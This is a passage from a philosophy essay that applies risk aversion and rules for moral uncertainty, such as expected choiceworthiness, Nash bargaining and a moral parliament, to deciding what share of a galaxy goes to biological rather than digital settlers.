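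Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues for allowing risk aversion. Suppose your values are linear, so each extra unit of some good is worth as much to you as the last. Most people would think it permissible to take 30 units for sure over an even chance of 100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 50 on average. Pettigrew infers that a theory of which outcomes are good does not settle how to choose between risky ways of reaching them. A person with linear values could therefore be entitled to give extra weight to the outcome in which the galaxy's digital minds feel nothing.

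One well-known rule of this kind, defended by the philosopher Lara Buchak, values a gamble by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting it. If the function squares the probability, an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth 25, so a certain 30 is better under this rule.

For settlers, the rule replaces q with q², so it treats a credence of 0.8 as 0.64. With logarithmic value and k = 100, this raises the best biological share from 20% to 36%. With linear value the share stays at zero, because 0.64 is still far above the break-even credence of 1%. A planner with linear value would have to raise 0.8 to about the 21st power before she sent any people, which means treating an 80% chance of success as less than 1%. She would then send only people, so no degree of this kind of caution would lead her to a mixture.

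The main argument against risk aversion about value concerns its implications for extinction. Pettigrew considers a donor who can slightly reduce the chance that humanity dies out this century, when a long happy future has a probability of one in 100,000 and a long miserable one has a probability of one in ten million. Counting only total happiness, the donation adds about a billion years of extremely happy life on average. But the donation also makes the miserable future slightly more likely, and a risk-averse rule gives that future the most weight, so it can favour hastening extinction. Pettigrew takes no side, but thinks many readers will blame the theory of value or the focus on consequences for this result, while others will blame the risk aversion.

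A galaxy of miserable people would be worse than a galaxy of digital minds that lack consciousness, which complicates the case for a biological reserve. A cautious person who counts only happiness and suffering might fund the reserve because she fears a galaxy without consciousness, then realize that she should fear a miserable one more and prefer to send nobody.

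## What rules for deciding under moral uncertainty recommend

Most of the calculations so far have treated 0.8 as the probability that digital minds have experiences. Whether they do is a question of fact, so a planner who is unsure of nothing else can weight each outcome by its probability, without a special rule for moral uncertainty.

Rules for moral uncertainty address the doubt a person would still have if she knew every fact. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who knows exactly what £20 would do if spent on a restaurant meal or on malaria nets but is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers.

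A planner choosing settlers could be in Alice's position. Suppose scientists prove that digital settlers have friendships, ambitions and satisfied desires but no experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would say that such settlers might still have good lives, and someone who thinks only lives with experiences matter would disagree. Suppose theory A counts digital and biological lives equally, and theory B counts only biological lives. The planner has credence 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and k is still 100. A galaxy with biological share s is then worth 100 − 99s on A and s on B.

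Rules for moral uncertainty support sending biological settlers only if she gives some credence to a theory on which digital lives don't count, either because it ties value to living bodies or because computers have turned out not to have experiences. Suppose instead that the facts are still open, she puts q at 0.8, and the rival to A is a theory that counts every life with experiences, digital or not. On that theory an all-digital galaxy is worth 80 on average and a biological one is worth 1, so its supporters also want computers at every star. Since the two theories agree, no rule for moral uncertainty would send any people.

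### The rules and the shares they give

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, show how rules can recommend different choices through the example of Kira, a diner who divides her credence among four views about eating animals. The view she finds most likely favours pork pie, the dish most likely to be permissible is linguine with clams, and the dish that no view strongly opposes is lentil curry. The two formulas above give these results for settlers.

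| Rule | How it chooses | Biological share | When the share changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Follows the theory with the highest credence | 0 | Credence in A falls below 50% |
| Favourite option | Picks the option most likely to be permissible | 0 | Credence in A falls below 50% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, common unit | Averages the theories' values, weighted by credence | 0 | Credence in A falls below 1% |
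| Expected choiceworthiness, equal ranges | Averages them after scaling each theory to the same range | 0 | Credence in A falls below 50% |
| Proportional division | Gives each theory resources in proportion to its credence | 20% | Gradually, with credence |
| Nash bargaining, zero fallback | Maximises a weighted product of the theories' gains | 20.2% | Gradually, with credence |
| Moral parliament | Delegates negotiate, then vote | 0 or 20% | Delegates make or fail to make a deal |

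The favourite-theory rule depends on how the planner counts theories. If she notices that A comes in five versions and gives each 16%, then B, at 20%, becomes her favourite and living people get the whole galaxy. The favourite-option rule avoids this as long as all five versions want the same digital minds. If each wants a different kind, no digital plan has more than 16% support, and living people again get the galaxy. Both rules also ignore the stakes, so they give the same answer whether k is 2 or 10^15. MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, argue against both and in favour of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness means the strength of the reasons for choosing an option.

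In a common unit, a biological life counts the same on A as on B. The expected choiceworthiness of a share s is then 80 − 79s, the same formula as under the break-even rule but with credence in A replacing q.

On A the best option is worth 100 and the worst 1, while on B the best is worth 1 and the worst 0. Scaling each theory so that its best option counts as 1 and its worst as 0 removes k from the sum. A's value becomes 1 − s, B's stays s, and the average is 0.8 − 0.6s. A still wins, but now only because the planner believes it more, not because digital settlers are so numerous. Each star moved from computers to people still changes the average by the same amount, so the average is a straight line that peaks at one end. Other ways of scaling, such as giving both theories the same variance, have the same result here because both theories' values are already straight lines.

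An option that nobody would choose can change the scale. Suppose the civilisation could also fill the galaxy with miserable digital minds, which is worth −100 on A and nothing on B. A's range doubles, so the gap between computers and people is now only about half of it, and A needs 67% credence to win instead of 50%. A planner can avoid this by leaving out of the range any option that is worse than some other option on one theory and better on none.

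Many people would want to deal with such a disagreement by proportional division. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a philanthropist who splits her donations among the charities that different moral views recommend, in proportion to her credence in each view. Some real philanthropists, they note, do something similar. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines an agent for each theory who receives resources in proportion to the credence in that theory and can then bargain with the others. If the agents have nothing to bargain over, B's agent uses 20% of the galaxy for people.

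Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, starts from a fallback, the outcome if the theories' representatives fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, measure how much each theory gains over the fallback, raise each gain to the power of the credence in that theory, and choose the option with the largest product. If the fallback is worth zero on both theories, the product is

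(100 − 99s)^0.8 × s^0.2.

The product peaks where 0.2/s = 79.2/(100 − 99s), so s = 20/99. A plan that sends no people makes B's gain zero, and therefore the product zero, so bargaining always gives B something here. Multiplying every value on A by a million would multiply every product by the same constant, so the size of k hardly matters. Maximising this product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains, so it gives the share that a planner with logarithmic value wanted under factual doubt.

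Bostrom (2009) proposed the moral parliament as a metaphor that is probably not literally correct but points in the right direction. The planner imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, here 80 for A and 20 for B. In the version that Newberry and Ord prefer, the delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Large parties therefore have a reason to make concessions to small ones. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates don't know this.

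This leaves the outcome for settlers undetermined. If the delegates expect a lottery, A's side expects 80.2 and B's expects 0.2. A deal that guarantees a 20% reserve is worth exactly the same to each side, so both are indifferent to it. People get 20% of the stars if the delegates make the deal, but otherwise the all-digital plan wins by 80 votes to 20. Slight risk aversion on both sides would be enough to settle the matter in favour of the reserve.

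### How the fallback changes the bargain

With these credences, the bargaining share is always a fifth of the way from the smallest reserve that B's representatives would accept to the largest that A's would accept, unless that point falls outside the possible range. Both sides' limits depend on the fallback.

| If there is no agreement | Worth on A | Worth on B | Biological share |
|---|---|---|---|
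| The galaxy stays empty | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Each theory gets its worst settlement plan | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| Computers fill half the stars and the rest stay empty | 50 | 0 | 10.1% |
| People fill a tenth of the stars and the rest stay empty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 28% |
| Computers fill every star | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Miserable digital minds fill the galaxy | −395 or worse | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, bargaining selects the option that is best according to B, although B has only 20% credence. Failing to reach a deal would be terrible on A and harmless on B, so A's representatives would accept any deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for this result, which they recognise as a kind of fanaticism, even though bargaining resists fanaticism better than expected choiceworthiness does.

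Moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if their talks broke down, and the fallback has to be chosen another way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates and ask which gives acceptable advice. If the fallback is whatever would happen anyway, and that is an all-digital galaxy, then B gets nothing and a forecast about power has settled a moral question. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar worry about weighing beings' preferences by their bargaining power, which they think comes perilously close to "might makes right". An empty galaxy or each theory's worst plan seems fairer as a fallback, and both give about 20%.

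### Trade between theories

In the basic case, bargaining does no better than a lottery because the same stars matter equally under both theories. When the theories place the most weight on different things, bargaining can produce a better result by the standards of both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to the homeless or to reducing the risk of human extinction. If she bargains over each choice separately, the rule recommends a coin flip for each. If she bargains over both together, she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction, because not killing matters enormously under common-sense morality and reducing extinction risk matters enormously under utilitarianism.

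The same happens with settlers if B's supporters care mostly about life near home. Suppose the Milky Way is worth 9 points and all other galaxies together are worth 1 under B, and the reverse under A. Separate bargains would reserve a fifth of each region for people, which gives A 8 points and B 2, ignoring the small value of biological lives under A. A single bargain covering both regions gives people the Milky Way and computers everything else, and each theory gets 9. This is the division by place that Forethought described. The same arithmetic works for time if B's supporters care mostly about the next million years and A's supporters don't mind when digital minds live.

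Expected choiceworthiness with equal ranges also recommends this division, provided the planner scales the theories over both regions together. If she scales them separately for each region, it recommends A in both.

Trade can also shrink the reserve. If B's supporters are as easily satisfied as Shulman and Bostrom suppose humans to be, so that 0.01% of the stars would give them 90% of what they want, both Nash bargaining and expected choiceworthiness with equal ranges give a reserve of 0.01%. In a common unit, with a whole galaxy of people worth 1 on both theories, the reserve is 0.01% if k is below about 2,250 and zero above that. Under proportional division, B's agent would start with 20% of the stars and could trade nearly all of them for something else. Several rules that disagree in the basic case therefore support a small reserve if a tiny share of the stars is enough to meet most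 of people's needs.

### Choosing the common unit

To calculate expected choiceworthiness in a common unit, the planner must know how much a unit of value on A is worth on B. Greaves and Ord survey ways to find out in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*. If two theories agree about some cases, she can match their units on those cases. A and B agree that biological lives have value and disagree only about who else counts, so it seems natural to give a biological life the same worth on both.

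*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* shows why the choice is dangerous. The problem is named after a puzzle about two sealed envelopes of money, in which swapping seems profitable whichever envelope you hold. Holden Karnofsky raised it in 2018 when comparing grants that help chickens with grants that help people. In the case of settlers, suppose that on B a digital life is worth one-millionth as much as a biological life, instead of nothing.

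- If a biological life is fixed at 1, a digital life is worth 0.8 on average. A hundred digital lives are then worth about 80 biological ones, so the planner sends computers.
- If a digital life is fixed at 1, a biological life is worth 1 on A and a million on B, about 200,000 on average. One biological life then outweighs a hundred digital ones by 2,000 to 1, so she sends people.

Nothing about the settlers or her credences has changed. The essay argues for using the value of human experience as the fixed unit. We know how bad a headache is from having one, and learning that the brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion would not make headaches matter less. We understand the suffering of chickens or machines only by comparison with our own. Their lives might also have no value, which would make them unusable as a unit.

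This argument is good when the doubt is about how much a digital mind's experience resembles ours, because the essay treats that as a factual question. It is weaker for A and B. Someone who values human lives for their satisfied desires and someone who values them for their felt pleasures may agree that a human life is good but disagree about why, so a human life is a less reliable shared unit than it appears. The essay acknowledges this difficulty. Suppose a pleasure might matter twice as much as a satisfied desire or half as much, with even odds. Fixing the pleasure at 1 makes the desire worth 1.25 on average, while fixing the desire at 1 makes the pleasure worth 1.25. The essay suggests doing the calculation once from each human starting point and using something like a moral parliament to decide between them.

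Greaves and Ord also describe the view that each theory has its own scale. There could be many versions of B that rank every option identically but differ in how much importance they assign to everything. The planner would then send only people if she thought a biological life mattered more than 396 times as much on B as on A. Even a credence of one in ten thousand in a version of B that makes biological lives a million times more important would outweigh A. Greaves and Ord call such theories "hysterical" and think it reasonable to give them very low credence, though here that credence would have to be below about one in 12,600 to avoid outweighing A.

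Finally, there may be no correct unit, and each person may reasonably choose her own, much as some philosophers think people may start with different probabilities. Of two planners with the same credences, one could then send biological settlers and the other digital ones without either making a mistake.

### Large populations

Greaves and Ord's main result is that, as the number of lives grows, expected choiceworthiness increasingly favours the Total View, which adds up everyone's well-being, over rivals such as the Average View. Suppose someone can add one moderately happy person to a much happier population. On the Average View this is bad, but the larger the population, the less one person lowers its average, so the harm shrinks towards zero. On the Total View the extra life is worth the same at any population size. With enough people, the expected value of adding her is therefore positive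 even if credence in the Total View is tiny. They find the same pattern for accepting a risk of extinction and for making sacrifices on Earth to found civilisations on other planets.

The argument also applies to the choice between settlers. Suppose biological settlers would have an average well-being of 12 and digital settlers only 10, but there would be a hundred times as many digital settlers. On the Average View, biological settlers are better by 2 points, whatever the size of the galaxy. On the Total View, digital settlers are better by 988 points for each biological person who could have lived there. Suppose also that the planner gives the Total View a credence of just 1%, and that one point of average well-being counts as much as a billion points of total well-being. Digital settlers are still the better choice if the galaxy has room for more than about 200 million people, and by Bostrom's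 figure it has room for 10^21.

This depends on using a scale that does not change with the size of the population. If the planner scales both views to the same range for this choice, her 99% credence in the Average View decides it and she sends people. Greaves and Ord expect some readers to take their result as a reason to reject expected choiceworthiness, and they have some sympathy with those readers. A result that Tarsney and Thomas proved could lead even someone certain of the Average View to a conclusion similar to the Total View's, if the universe already holds enough other beings.

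Shulman and Bostrom conclude from Greaves and Ord's paper that, depending on how one handles uncertainty about population ethics, it may be best to give all resources to digital minds that get enormous well-being from them, even if one thinks this is unlikely to be the best use. Or it may be best to reserve some for existing humans, even if one thinks digital minds would likely use them better. They find the second conclusion more plausible. The table of rules shows the same contrast, but their reserve is for people already alive, who might not want to settle any stars.

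### Delegates who would not mind an empty galaxy

A and B both assume that a star with good lives around it is better than an empty one. On the view that Greaves and Ord call presentism, only past and present people matter, so future settlers of either kind have no value. If settling the stars leaves present people no worse off, presentism ranks every biological share equally. In that case, it adds the same amount to every option's expected choiceworthiness and multiplies every Nash product by the same factor. Suppose the planner gives presentism 50%, A 40% and B 10%. Nash bargaining with a zero fallback still puts the biological share at about 20%, because A still has four times B's credence. Under proportional division, presentism's delegates would control half the stars and would presumably trade them for better medicine on Earth.

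But presentists need not be indifferent. They would oppose any expedition that made present people poorer. They might also support some digital settlement, since Shulman and Bostrom point out that people already alive could gain more years of life as uploads running faster on better hardware. On a presentist view, using a star to power uploads of today's people has value if uploads matter morally and remain the same people. Filling its system with newly created minds or newborn babies has none.

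Suffering-focused views can change the answer much more. Suppose theory C counts only suffering, so that no outcome is better than an empty galaxy, and that the credences are 60% in A, 15% in B and 25% in C. Suppose also that the suffering in a typical life, digital or biological, is h times as bad on C as the whole life is good on A. Then, in a common unit, filling the galaxy with computers is worth 60 − 25h, filling it with people is worth 0.75 − 0.25h, and leaving it empty is worth 0.

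- If h is below about 2.4, the planner sends only computers.
- If h is between about 2.4 and 3, she sends only people.
- If h is above 3, she sends nobody.

Sending people is the recommended choice in the middle band because a biological life has value under both A and B, so it takes more suffering to outweigh that value. The band is narrow, and beyond it the planner chooses a galaxy without experience, the outcome they were originally worried about.

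Nash bargaining gives each theory something instead. If every settled star is equally bad on C, and each theory's fallback is its worst option, about 60% of the stars go to computers, 15% go to people and 25% stay empty. But C's delegates object to settlement because of the suffering it would bring, and engineers might be able to build digital minds that never suffer, whereas biological people are harder to redesign. If C's delegates would accept painless digital minds as readily as empty stars, they would side with A's delegates, and about 85% of the stars would go to computers and 15% to people. Shulman and Bostrom think a policy most people could support would include measures against mass-producing misery, even if that left humans somewhat worse off.

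Shulman and Bostrom also describe asymmetric views on which people have no duty to create happy beings but must keep the future's total well-being above zero. A delegate with that view might ask for some very happy digital minds to offset suffering elsewhere, and would not need more stars once the total was positive. Winning such delegates' support for A would therefore take few concessions.

### Objections to a moral parliament

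The best-known technical problem is that majority voting can produce a cycle. Suppose the planner gives equal credence to A, B and C. A's delegates prefer computers to people and people to empty stars. B's prefer people, then empty stars that people might settle later, then computers. C's prefer empty stars, then painless computers, then people. Two-thirds of the parliament would choose computers over people, two-thirds people over empty stars, and two-thirds empty stars over computers. The outcome therefore depends on which two options the delegates vote on.

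Newberry and Ord admit that this is a major defect, but they think a rule can hardly avoid it without being fanatical. The devil's trades illustrated this dilemma. A parliament that considers all the options in one session would at least not reverse itself from one session to the next.

That reply raises a second difficulty, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. When the delegates decided on the Milky Way and the other galaxies separately, A got 8 points and B got 2, but when they considered them together, both got 9. A parliament that takes decisions one at a time can therefore end up with a set of policies that every delegate would reject in favour of another. A parliament that settles every question at once avoids this but is too complicated for anyone to use. Newberry and Ord recommend convening a parliament for well-defined decisions with serious moral stakes,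 and the settlement of a galaxy surely qualifies. But B's delegates might prefer to give up stars in return for concessions about life on Earth, which a parliament convened on settlement would never discuss.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a further flaw in the bargaining version, and it is the most serious one for anyone who wants biological settlers as insurance. On both theories, a guaranteed 20% reserve is worth exactly as much as a lottery with a 20% chance of sending only people and an 80% chance of sending only computers. Bargaining therefore ranks the two equally, even though the lottery would probably leave the galaxy with nothing of value according to B. They doubt that a donor who likes to split her money between two causes would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin and give it all to one. If she wouldn't, they suspect that each extra dollar she gives to a cause does less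 good than the last, in which case expected choiceworthiness would already recommend splitting. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, with bargaining's resistance to fanaticism as the most likely reason to disagree.

Finally, a parliament needs rules, and political theorists have never agreed on the best ones. Newberry and Ord reply that this is a challenge to overcome, not a decisive objection. They also show that many of the rival rules can be seen as parliaments with particular procedures. Following one's favourite theory amounts to giving the largest party absolute power, and maximising expected choiceworthiness amounts to letting every delegate score every option while forbidding deals. A planner who uses a parliament to choose between an all-digital galaxy and a 20% reserve therefore has to choose its procedure first,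 and that choice can determine the outcome.
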